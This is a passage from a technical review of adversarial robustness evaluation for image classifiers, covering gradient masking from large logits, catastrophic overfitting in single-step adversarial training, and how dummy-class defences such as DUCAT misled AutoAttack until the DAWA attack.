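| CIFAR-10, largest change | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the largest pixel change rose from about three brightness levels to about six, which is a real difference. Six levels is still within the usual budget of eight, and forcing a particular wrong class is harder than causing any error.

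They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate dropped quickly as the temperature rose, as the original work had reported. The average distance that their Euclidean attack needed to cause an error did not change with temperature (the correlation was −0.05). Raising the temperature had made JSMA fail more often without moving the misclassified inputs any farther from the original images.

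Another of their tests did not use the distilled network's gradient. They made adversarial images on an ordinary network, requiring the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by a set amount, and then showed the images to the distilled network. With a lead of 40, nearly all of them fooled it. A lead of about 20 was enough between two ordinary networks, so distillation made the transfer harder but did not prevent it.

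### Dividing the logits of one fixed network

A distilled network and an ordinary one come from separate training runs, so they differ in more than the size of their logits. In 2020, Croce and Hein isolated the effect of logit size by dividing the logits of a single trained network by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. They used the CIFAR-10 network from neural level sets, a defence by Atzmon and colleagues that Yang and colleagues later listed as a baseline. They attacked it on 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD on the CE loss, at ε = 0.031, which is just under 8/255.

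With undivided logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

Dividing the logits doesn't change any prediction, because it keeps their order. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore the same at all four scales, and any difference in accuracy under attack must come from the attack. An image that fools the network at one scale fools it at every scale, so the lowest of the four results is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy at all of them.

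To see how much division is needed, suppose the two highest logits differ by 3,000. Dividing by 10 leaves a gap of 300, and the 32-bit gradient is still zero. Dividing by 100 leaves 30, so the wrong-class derivative is nonzero but the true-class derivative still rounds to zero. Dividing by 1,000 leaves 3, and both derivatives are accurate. A much larger divisor would make all the probabilities nearly equal, so the attack would put as much effort into raising hopeless classes as into raising the closest rival.

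Croce and Hein's results on the full test set show how completely the CE attack had failed on this network. They ran PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum, and then APGD, using five starting points each time. With the CE loss, all seven attacks left accuracy at 78.94%. Such different attacks would be unlikely to agree to the second decimal place if they had been following a gradient. The 2.4-point drop from clean accuracy probably came from the random starting points. With the margin loss, the same seven attacks left accuracy between 40% and 42.3%, in line with what Yu and Xu later measured. Square Attack left it at 47.99%.

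The paper that introduced neural level sets had reported 43.17% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was not far off. Yang and colleagues' later, much higher figures for the same defence were less accurate. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the original evaluation was further off. It reported 97.35%, but accuracy fell to about 93% under APGD with the margin loss and to 90.86% under Square Attack. Changing the loss there exposed most, but not all, of the errors that the CE attack had missed.

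### Losses that set their own scale

An evaluator who divides logits by hand has to guess the right number. The margin loss needs no divisor, but its gradient still grows and shrinks with the logits, so Croce and Hein point out that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask it too. The loss they built into AutoAttack, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

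Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. Any common factor in the logits cancels out. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because with the second-highest, the ratio would equal −1 for every correctly classified image, and its gradient would be zero.

Yu and Xu's 2023 loss, called MIFPE for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors", keeps the CE loss but rescales the logits first:

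$$\mathrm{MIFPE}(z,y) = \mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{T z}{\Delta},\, y\right), \qquad \Delta = z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_2}, \qquad T = 1.$$

In this formula, T is only a scale factor, unrelated to distillation. Δ is held constant when the gradient is computed. After the division, the gap between the two highest logits is exactly 1 for every image at every step, however large the network's original logits are.

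The table shows how each loss behaves when the logits are 6, 4 and 1, with 6 for the true class, and when the same logits are multiplied by 100.

| Loss | Logits 6, 4, 1 | Logits 600, 400, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 0.133 | 0 (gradient also 0) |
| Margin | −2 | −200 |
| DLR | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| MIFPE | 0.372 | 0.372 |

A loss that ignores scale is not the best choice on every network. On neural level sets, the DLR attacks reduced accuracy to between 44% and 57%, and the plain margin loss did better. On another defence, the best DLR attack reduced accuracy to 35%, while the best margin attack reduced it only to 57%. Across all the networks they compared, Croce and Hein found that the margin loss was at most five points better than DLR and sometimes 21 points worse, so they preferred DLR.

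Yu and colleagues asked in 2025 whether a gap of 1 is the best one for MIFPE. They look for the gap $t$ that gives the leading term of the gradient the largest weight, because rounding then does it the least harm. If an untargeted attack has not yet succeeded, that weight is

$$g(t) = \frac{t}{\Delta}\,(1 - p_{\pi_1}),$$

where $p_{\pi_1}$ is the top class's probability after rescaling. A large $t$ brings this probability close to 1 and the bracket close to 0, while a small $t$ shrinks the factor in front. The best value lies in between and depends on the logits, so their version, T-MIFPE, recalculates it at every step. For the logits 6, 4 and 1 it comes to about 1.1, and the weight is less than 1% larger than at a gap of 1.

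The two versions perform almost equally, as expected with so little to gain. Yu and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss on 30 networks. On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks with the usual budget of 8/255, T-MIFPE and MIFPE never differed by more than 0.2 points. On neural level sets, T-MIFPE left 40.12% and MIFPE 40.15%, almost the same as the plain margin.

The comparison with CE is more useful. T-MIFPE found more errors than CE on 29 of the 30 networks and nearly the same number on the other. On 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under T-MIFPE was within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack, which uses at least 49 times as many iterations. The exception was a network defended with MMA training, where accuracy was 47.05% under T-MIFPE and 39.76% under AutoAttack. All these attacks were untargeted, although the theory also covers targeted ones.

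Yu and colleagues take the consistent advantage over CE as evidence that rounding errors are CE's basic weakness. This is convincing for neural level sets, but probably not for most of the other networks. On TRADES, whose logit gaps reach only about 10, T-MIFPE left accuracy at 53.27%, two points lower than CE did. Even at a gap of 10, rounding changes the weight of the leading term by about 0.25%, which seems far too little to make CE miss adversarial examples for 2% of the images.

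Rescaling also changes the direction of the gradient, and this may matter more. With logits of 6, 4 and 1, plain CE gives the third class 5% as much weight as the second, while MIFPE gives it 22%. An attack that gives significant weight to more than one rival class may find errors that plain CE misses, even with perfect arithmetic. Running plain CE on TRADES in 64-bit numbers would help separate the two explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include this run.

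### Zero gradients on ballot papers

The networks in all these cases were designed as defences, but Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found the same failure in networks that nobody had tried to protect. They studied how machine learning might read paper ballots in United States elections, where a scanner has to decide whether a voter has filled in a small bubble. They assumed the attacker was a compromised printing firm that produces ballots that look blank to a person but marked to the scanner. They used common types of classifier rather than copies of any voting machine in use.

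Mahmood and colleagues trained six models on data sets of up to 466,382 images, each 40 by 50 pixels. PGD, APGD and a related attack with momentum failed against the three convolutional networks. These networks still classified some images correctly even when the attacker could change the images without limit, which is a sign of gradient masking. Mahmood and colleagues traced the failure to numerical instability, which made the computed gradients zero. As far as they know, every earlier example of gradient masking had come from a defence.

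This may be because the task is easy. A network that tells blank bubbles from filled ones almost perfectly can keep lowering its CE loss by widening the gap between its two logits, so ordinary training might make the gap wide enough for rounding to matter.

DLR did not apply directly, because a classifier with two classes has no third-highest logit. Mahmood and colleagues therefore modified it into what they describe as an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's margin loss, which overcame the masking. Printing and scanning the altered ballots removed much of the perturbation, but some attacks still worked often enough to matter in a close race.

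Zero gradients are no evidence that a defence works, because they can appear after routine training. An evaluator who knows that a network has no defence may be less likely to look for them.

### What this implies for super-fitted networks

Super-fitting uses neither distillation nor the training method of neural level sets, so none of these results measures its robustness directly. Croce and Hein's tables include a closer comparison, a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues that replaces the CE loss in training. Pang and colleagues tested it with and without adversarial training. One version scored 93.52% on clean images and about 86% under PGD with the CE loss, but about 0.5% under PGD with the margin loss and 0.00% under AutoAttack. This was evidently the version without adversarial training, since the other kept 43.48% under AutoAttack. Croce and Hein do not say how wide this network's logit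 gaps were, so rounding may not be the cause of its high score under the CE attack. But the result shows that a network trained on clean images can score as well against CE attacks as a super-fitted one and have no measurable robustness.

Ordinary overfitting does not seem to help either. Carlini and Wagner's undistilled CIFAR-10 network classified 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of new ones, and their attack still needed to change pixels by only about three levels on average. But Yang and colleagues trained for far longer, so this is only weak evidence about super-fitting. Attacking the distilled CIFAR-10 network required almost twice as large a change as attacking the undistilled one, which is a reason not to assume that a network with very large logits has exactly zero robustness.

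An evaluator could also keep the CE loss and divide a super-fitted network's logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which requires no retraining. Because the gaps may vary widely between images, MIFPE would be better than a single divisor.

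## Single-step adversarial training: robust only to the attack used in training

Super-fitting and defensive distillation use no attack in training. Adversarial training does, so the weights can adapt to that attack directly. In its usual form, the method looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed perturbation of image $x_i$, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. In practice, an attack on each batch of images approximates the inner maximum, so a weak attack gives a training loss below the true maximum.

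PGD is the usual choice for the inner attack, but it is slow. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does each weight update. PGD-10 therefore needs eleven forward-backward passes per batch and FGSM needs two, which should make FGSM training 5.5 times faster. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) measured 11.0 seconds per epoch for FGSM and 59.1 for PGD-10, a factor of 5.4, in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes another shortcut, "free" adversarial training, which updates the perturbation and the weights together, several times on the same batch.

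### From label leaking to catastrophic overfitting

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed training on FGSM images when they introduced the attack. Two years later, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that networks trained this way could classify FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and changes the image so regularly that the network can learn to infer the label from the change. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking and recommended single-step attacks that do not use the true label.

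Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found in *Fast is better than free* that FGSM training, long dismissed as ineffective, could work if the attack started from a random point within the budget. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points.

| Start of the FGSM step | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
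| Random point | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random point | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random point | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

A network trained with seven steps of PGD scored 50.69% but took 69 minutes to train instead of 12. The two networks that scored 0.00% had been fairly robust earlier in training. Wong and colleagues called this sudden loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting, and when they stopped training before it happened, the networks scored 38.86% and 40.38%.

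Both failed settings put every perturbation on the edge of the budget. A step of ε from the original image lands exactly on the edge. A step of 2ε from a random point within the budget always reaches or passes the edge, and clipping moves any overshoot back to it. With a step of 10/255, only about five-eighths of the pixel values end up on the edge, and the rest change by between a quarter of ε and nearly all of it. Wong and colleagues suggest that networks trained only on the edge overfit to this restricted set of perturbations.

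The random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse. With a step of 1.25ε, Lin and colleagues got 43.17% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 but 0.00% at 12/255. A larger network collapsed even at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argued in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) that the random start helps mainly because it makes the average perturbation smaller. They linked the collapse to gradients that change direction within the perturbation budget, so that a single step no longer approximates the worst case. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises these changes, but the extra backpropagation raised the time per epoch to 36.1 seconds in Lin and colleagues' tests.

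### Errors between the image and the training attack

After a collapse, accuracy under FGSM can be far higher than accuracy under PGD. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with randomly started FGSM at ε = 16/255. In one run, the final model's accuracy was 80.80% on clean images, 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under PGD-10.

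Such a network is not even robust to FGSM at every step size. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) varied the FGSM step size on a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network therefore misclassifies points very close to the image, and the training attack steps over them to a point that the network classifies correctly. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting, and their remedy is to vary the step size during training.

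PGD-10 finds the errors even with the same loss as FGSM, because it recomputes the gradient after each small step. The vanishing cross-entropy gradient of a super-fitted network is therefore not the cause of this false robustness.

### The collapse from batch to batch

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. In three runs, robustness collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. Accuracy under PGD-10, measured once per epoch, fell from 45% to 0.5% without warning. Pan therefore saved a checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights, every 100 batches.

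Each checkpoint had two parts: the current weights and their exponential moving average, a running average that shifts by 0.05% towards the current weights after every batch. Between two successive checkpoints, the network with the current weights changed as follows:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Cosine between the training-attack and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

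The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. For images with 3,072 numbers, two random directions have a cosine near 0, so after the collapse the FGSM step matched the direction of the PGD perturbation about as well as a random step would.

The averaged weights stayed at 44–46% accuracy under PGD-10 throughout. Pan had to recompute the statistics stored in the network's normalisation layers, because the averaged network otherwise scored no better than chance. Some of this stability is delay, because the average moves only about 5% of the way to a new set of weights in 100 batches. Delay probably doesn't explain all of it, because in seven of the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in an earlier benchmark, the average did not collapse within 100 epochs. On CIFAR-100, however, it collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check.

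In finer measurements, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the main drop in robustness, which took about 75 batches. Teymourian and colleagues found a similar warning sign by comparing the gradients at the start and end of the FGSM step, both of which training already computes. In their example, these gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

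About 16% of the network's robust images stopped being robust at least 100 batches before the median image did. At the outset, the true class led by a median of 1.02 logits on these images and 1.62 on the others. A second training run lost its robust images in a similar order (rank correlation 0.48), so the order depends partly on the images.

While accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed, accuracy under a three-step PGD with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. An attack with more than one step can therefore still miss the failure. Even a long attack can miss much of it. Another of Pan's collapsed networks scored 25.62% under 50-step PGD but 7.57% under AutoAttack.

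### Why the training loss barely changes

Pan next tested whether the training loss registers the change. If $\bar w$ is the averaged weights and $w$ the current ones, the networks between them have weights

$$w(\alpha) = \bar w + \alpha\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

Pan evaluated such networks for 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, and reran the training attack at every α. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along each path and was no lower at the collapsed end. On the six paths from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69–77% of its value, and the sharpest fall began at an α of about 0.6 to 0.8.

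The training loss is computed only on the images that FGSM returns. Once those images no longer cause errors, the errors that PGD would find can multiply without affecting the loss. Training follows the slope of the loss, so it isn't directed at removing them. Pan concludes that nothing pushes the weights back towards robustness, and that random variation between batches lets them drift away from it.

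The loss may be less flat than 7.5% suggests. Pan's training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which trains the network to spread about 40% of the probability over the classes instead of giving it all to the true one. With ten classes, the lowest possible loss is then roughly 1.5, and a network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of only 2.3. If the interpolation used this loss, a band of 7.5% either side of, say, 1.9 would cover more than a third of the range between them. The fact that the collapsed end had no lower loss would still matter, but it would be too strong to say that the loss barely reflects the change.

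Random drift is also a doubtful explanation for plain FGSM training. Pan says that the drift there has a persistent bias, which eventually shifts the averaged weights too. Something must then be pushing the weights in a particular direction, and the flat loss does not explain what.

### Abnormal examples and backdoor triggers

Lin and colleagues focused on images for which the training attack, FGSM, lowers the loss instead of raising it. They call these abnormal adversarial examples. In a run at ε = 16/255, a few appeared well before the collapse. Their number was 19 times higher when the collapse began and 66 times higher one epoch later.

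Lin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which a slightly distorted class boundary produces a few abnormal examples, and training on them distorts the boundary further, which produces more abnormal examples. The rising count alone is weak evidence for this, because an attack that stops working will produce more of them anyway. Leaving the abnormal examples out of training was a better test, and it delayed the collapse, as the theory predicts, but did not prevent it. Lin and colleagues reply that leaving them out does not smooth the boundary that produces them. They also found abnormal examples in PGD-trained networks, so a few of them are evidently not enough to cause a collapse.

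Zhao and colleagues compare the failure to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a small pattern, or trigger, to some training images so that the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. They argue that FGSM perturbations come to contain a pattern typical of each image's true class, and that the network learns to recognise this pattern instead of the altered image. This explanation is close to label leaking. If it is right, the collapse will stop if the perturbations lose their class patterns.

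To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a term to the training loss that pushes each perturbation's direction away from the average for its class. At ε = 16/255, the added term prevented the collapse and raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.00% to 14.76%. But it also makes perturbations more varied in general, which might help even if there were no triggers.

Zhao and colleagues' other measurements fit the theory less well. The perturbations of different classes were easy to tell apart before the collapse but overlapped after it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the perturbations had come to identify the class. They take the overlap as a sign that a separate pathway in the network now dominates the gradient, and say that the class patterns contribute only marginally in one of their two training methods. It is unclear how such a weak pattern could have so large an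 effect.

### What the remedies achieve under AutoAttack

Each explanation comes with its own remedy. Lin and colleagues penalise abnormal examples when FGSM lowers their loss, and when it changes their logits more than those of normal examples. Zhao and colleagues found weights far from their layer's average size in collapsed networks, so they penalise such weights. Pan resets the weights to their moving average whenever accuracy under PGD-10 on a held-out set falls more than eight percentage points below its best value.

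The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues trained for 30 epochs and tested the final network. The runs Pan reports lasted 100 epochs, and the test used the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, so a network that collapsed late in training could still score well.

| Training method | 8/255, 30 epochs | 8/255, 100 epochs | 16/255, 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
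| FGSM with a random start | 43.17 | 43.09 | 0.00 |
| GradAlign | 44.82 | 47.99 | 19.60 |
| N-FGSM (more noise, no clipping) | 44.43 | 47.77 | 19.06 |
| N-FGSM with the penalty on abnormal examples | 44.79 | 47.38 | 20.18 |
| Pan's method with resets | – | 50.45 | – |
| PGD | 46.95 | 44.33 | 22.29 |
| PGD with averaged weights | – | 50.49 | – |

The penalty on abnormal examples helps most clearly where the basic method collapses. Adding it to FGSM with a random start at 16/255 raised accuracy from 0.00% to 17.03%. Adding it to N-FGSM, which had not collapsed at these budgets, changed accuracy by about one point at most. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the benchmark runs with the penalty averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65, which suggests that it did not prevent collapse in some of them.

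At a perturbation budget of 16/255, Zhao and colleagues' penalty on outlying weights raised final accuracy from 0.00% to 15.70% for FGSM with a random start, and from 0.00% to 22.21% for a variant that starts from perturbations accumulated in earlier epochs. With the penalty, all three runs of each method were stable. GradAlign collapsed in every run in the same experiments, although Lin and colleagues had reached 19.60% accuracy with it at the same budget. A remedy's success evidently depends on other training settings too.

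Most of Pan's lead over the other fast methods comes not from the resets but from the underlying training method, which penalises differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked copy. Without resets, two of four runs collapsed, while the other two averaged 50.67%, slightly more than the average with resets. With resets, none of four runs collapsed, but only one had triggered a reset. Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

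In the run that did need resets, their success depended heavily on timing. The run finished at 50.61% with a threshold of eight points but at 7.94% with a threshold of ten, because the reset then came later and used averaged weights that had already deteriorated. A single reset at a fixed epoch, without monitoring, also rescued the run, which finished at 49.99%. On plain FGSM training, resets reached only 38.34%, about the same as choosing the best checkpoint of the averaged weights.

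### Do the three explanations conflict?

In all three accounts, the training attack stops finding the errors that PGD finds. Abnormal examples are cases where the training attack's step makes an image easier to classify, and a class pattern in the perturbation could be one reason for this. The flat loss that Pan describes would explain why training does not correct the problem.

They disagree about whether training pushes the network towards collapse. If the network can recognise the class from the perturbation, using that pattern should lower the training loss, so training would favour it. In Pan's interpolation, the loss was no lower at the collapsed end. But such a push should also produce biased drift, which Pan reports for plain FGSM training. Repeating the interpolation without label smoothing would be a fairer test, because smoothing hides part of what the network gains by becoming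 more confident.

The two papers also differ on where in the network the change occurs. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the outlying weights form most of the harmful pathway. Pan concludes that the change is spread across the network, because resetting the most-changed blocks of weights to their pre-collapse values raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4.3% to 13.3%, while the healthy network reached 40.9%. The findings may be compatible, because the outliers could be scattered over many layers and the two experiments used different budgets.

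Finding a remedy that prevents a collapse does not establish what causes it. Noise, smoother gradients, smaller outliers and weight resets can all prevent a collapse, and several of them could do so by keeping FGSM effective, whatever first made it fail.

### Robust overfitting: new images, not new attacks

Adversarial training can also overfit to the training images. In *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020), Rice, Wong and Kolter found that during long PGD training, accuracy under attack kept rising on the training images but eventually fell on test images. They called this robust overfitting and found that stopping training early was an effective remedy.

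Running PGD on the training images distinguishes robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting. After robust overfitting, the network still withstands PGD on those images but does worse on new ones, whereas after catastrophic overfitting it fails on both. Robust overfitting does not produce false robustness if the evaluator uses test images, because PGD measures the decline on them correctly.

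Both failures seem to appear when Lin and colleagues extend training from 30 to 200 epochs at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under PGD collapsed catastrophically for FGSM with a random start, from 46.01% to 0.00%. For N-FGSM it fell from 47.91% to 36.98%, while clean accuracy rose by nearly three points. The N-FGSM decline looks like robust overfitting, but confirming that would require accuracy under attack on the training images, which they do not report.

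Researchers disagree about how closely robust and catastrophic overfitting are related. Lin and colleagues reported that methods against robust overfitting did not prevent catastrophic overfitting, and concluded that the latter was an independent phenomenon. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, Lin (2025) later argued that in ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting alike, the network memorises particular training patterns too strongly.

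One of Pan's collapsed runs is hard to classify. It kept 59.2% accuracy under 10-step PGD on held-out images, and its attack directions looked healthy, but it scored 25.6% under 50-step PGD on test images. Pan believes the network had memorised the held-out distribution. But the two figures come from different attacks as well as different images, and AutoAttack reduced accuracy on test images further, to 7.57%. Running the same attack on both sets of images would show how much of the gap comes from the attack and how much from the images.

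## Dummy classes: a defence that the standard attack set overrated

In the cases so far, AutoAttack found errors that weaker attacks had missed. But on a defence called DUCAT, AutoAttack itself missed many errors that were easy to reach, because it searched for the wrong kind of error.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed DUCAT, short for dummy classes-based adversarial training, in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, and revised the paper in 2025. Adversarial training makes a network more robust but less accurate on clean images, and they wanted to avoid that loss of accuracy. Standard adversarial training teaches the network to give an image and its perturbed copy the same label, and Wang and colleagues argue that this requirement is too strict. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four methods of adversarial training and attacked them with PGD-10. For more than 80%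 of the test images, either all four networks withstood the attack or all four failed. Some images are evidently hard for every method, but this doesn't show that the shared label is the cause, because images close to a class boundary would produce the same pattern.

### A second output for every class

A classifier with C classes normally has C outputs. DUCAT doubles the last layer, so that each class k has a partner, the dummy class k + C. If class 3 is "cat", its dummy is for perturbed cats. The network picks the highest of its 2C logits, and a final step outside the network maps dummy classes back to real ones:

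$$\hat y = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } g \le C \\ g - C & \text{if } g > C \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } g = \arg\max_{k=1,\dots,2C} z_k .$$

A perturbed cat that lands in the dummy class therefore still gets the answer "cat".

Wang and colleagues link each class to its dummy with "two-hot" labels, which can split the probability between the two. By default, a clean image of class y has a label of 0.75 for y and 0.25 for its dummy, y + C. A perturbed image's label can also be split, but the default puts all the probability on the dummy. On CIFAR-10, training runs for 130 epochs and uses these labels only from epoch 105, so DUCAT mostly fine-tunes a network that has already had ordinary adversarial training.

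The reported gains were large. Adding DUCAT to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%, averaged over three runs. On a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 50.96% to 58.77%. Only TRADES gained little. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose by half a percentage point, and its clean accuracy fell by two points.

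Wang and colleagues knew that dummy classes could produce false robustness. In a toy experiment, they trained a network with hard labels, which put clean images entirely in the original class and perturbed images entirely in the dummy class. The network did very well on clean images and under PGD-10, the attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. They concluded that it had overfitted to the images PGD-10 produced, and chose the two-hot labels to prevent this. Starting DUCAT at epoch 100 instead of 105 also produced a gap of up to 20 points between accuracy under PGD-10 and accuracy under AutoAttack.

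The default labels differ from the toy experiment's only for clean images, and that difference may have helped the defence for another reason. When the label gives 0.75 to class y and 0.25 to its dummy, the cross-entropy (CE) loss is lowest when y is three times as probable as the dummy, a logit gap of log 3 (about 1.1), and all other classes have probabilities near zero. For a well-fitted clean image, the dummy class is then the runner-up by a wide margin, so an attack that lowers the true class's logit will usually reach it first. The better AutoAttack score may be partly due to this harmless class having become easier to reach.

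### A successful attack with the right answer

In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) identified the problem. Two of them, Yu and Xu, had earlier devised the MIFPE loss. The paper's argument is easiest to follow on a small example, in which the image shows a cat and there are three classes (cat, dog and ship) and therefore six logits.

| Logits | Cat | Dog | Ship | Dummy cat | Dummy dog | Dummy ship | Final answer |
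|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | cat |
| Perturbation A | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | cat |
| Perturbation B | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | dog |

For perturbation A, the usual margin loss is 5 − 3 = +2, which counts as a success under the attack's rule. But the highest logit belongs to the dummy cat, so the final answer is still "cat". Perturbation B causes a real error, but its usual margin loss is only +1, so an attack that maximises this loss would choose A. An attack that maximises the CE loss would also choose A, because that loss is 2.25 for A and 1.76 for B.

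The attack succeeds only if some other class beats both the true class and its dummy:

$$\max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+C\}} z_i \;-\; \max(z_y,\, z_{y+C}) \;>\; 0 .$$

By this measure, A scores 2.5 − 5 = −2.5 and B scores 4 − 3.5 = +0.5. Predicting another class's dummy counts as an error, because the model labels a cat "dog" when it predicts the dummy dog class.

AutoAttack's stopping rule makes the problem worse. Once one of its attacks has changed which output is highest, AutoAttack treats the image as broken and stops attacking it. If it receives all 2C outputs, it can stop at perturbation A. When the evaluator then runs the perturbed image through the complete defence, the mapping restores "cat", and the image counts as robust. Even an attack aimed at "dog" may reach the dummy cat class first and stop there.

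Stopping early is only part of the explanation, because PGD can run all its steps and still move towards the dummy class. On the network trained with PGD and DUCAT, 100 steps of PGD left accuracy at 62.71%, while a Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses the margin, left it at 73.03%. On neural level sets, replacing CE with the margin had shown that half the network's apparent robustness was false, but here the margin was much weaker. It includes only the strongest rival class, which on this network is often the dummy, while CE also puts some weight on the other classes.

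This can happen even when the gradients are correct, so the usual signs of gradient masking may not appear. As the budget grew from 2/255 to 32/255, DUCAT's accuracy under AutoAttack fell steadily from 74.70% to 6.74%, as expected. PGD training without DUCAT kept only 0.39% at 32/255, and Wang and colleagues took the difference as evidence that their defence generalises to unfamiliar budgets. An attack that keeps ending in the dummy class would also produce such a difference.

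### The mapping that the attacker was not supposed to know

In their threat model, Wang and colleagues assume the attacker can see the network's weights and its 2C outputs but not the final mapping. They argue that the mapping is not part of the network's computation and that, because the dummy classes could be in any order, the attacker would need many queries to work out the pairs.

Keeping the mapping between real and dummy classes secret offers little protection. DUCAT trains the network to rank each dummy class second on clean images of the corresponding real class. An attacker who has the weights can therefore run a few labelled cat images through their own copy and see which dummy class scores highest. With ten classes, this takes moments and requires no queries to the deployed system. A more basic problem is that secrecy doesn't remove any errors, though it may make them harder to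 find.

In the appendix, Wang and colleagues considered an attacker who notices the doubled last layer and tries to get round it. They reasoned that such an attacker might target a particular class to avoid the true class's dummy, so they ran PGD-10 towards randomly chosen classes. With PGD training and DUCAT, accuracy was 70.23% when the targets were original classes and 70.77% when they were dummies. Accuracy under untargeted PGD-10 was lower, at 65.10%, so they concluded that targeted attacks were less dangerous.

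This was a weak test, because a random target is often a class that the image cannot reach within the budget. A thorough targeted attack tries every wrong class, as AutoAttack's targeted attacks do on CIFAR-10. Even so, the results were a warning sign, since DUCAT's eight-point advantage under untargeted PGD-10, averaged over the four training methods, disappeared under the random-target attack. The PGD-trained network scored 73.02% without DUCAT, nearly three points more than with it. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that robustness was only similar with and without DUCAT here, but emphasised DUCAT's higher clean accuracy.

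Two months before DUCAT appeared, Levi and Kontorovich (2024) had already described the danger of an attack ending in the paired class. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* presents a closely related defence that also gives every class an adversarial partner and predicts the class whose pair contains the highest output, but it uses hard labels. Its training attack targets a random class other than the true one and its partner, because untargeted PGD could move an image into the partner class. Levi and Kontorovich suggest confining an untargeted attack to the original classes. They aimed to add a useful amount of robustness while keeping clean accuracy high, and did not claim record robustness. They report 95.01% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

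Restricting the attack to the original classes stops it from targeting the dummy, but does not make it lower the dummy's logit. For perturbation A, such an attack would raise "dog" above "cat" but leave the dummy cat's logit, at 5, higher than both.

### How DAWA lowers both logits

Yu and colleagues changed the stopping rule to the correct condition and replaced the loss. DAWA maximises a weighted sum of two CE losses, one for the true class and one for its dummy:

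$$L = \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(z', y) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(z', y+C), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+C})}} .$$

Here z′ denotes the logits divided by the gap between the two highest, the rescaling used in MIFPE. The weight α is close to 1 when the true class scores higher than its dummy and close to 0 when the dummy scores higher, so the attack concentrates on whichever is higher. The constant c controls how sharply α switches between these values, and the gradient is computed with α held fixed.

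With c = 2, this loss is 0.73 for perturbation A and 1.69 for perturbation B, so DAWA prefers the real error. The derivatives show how it gets there. If $p_i$ is the probability of class i after rescaling,

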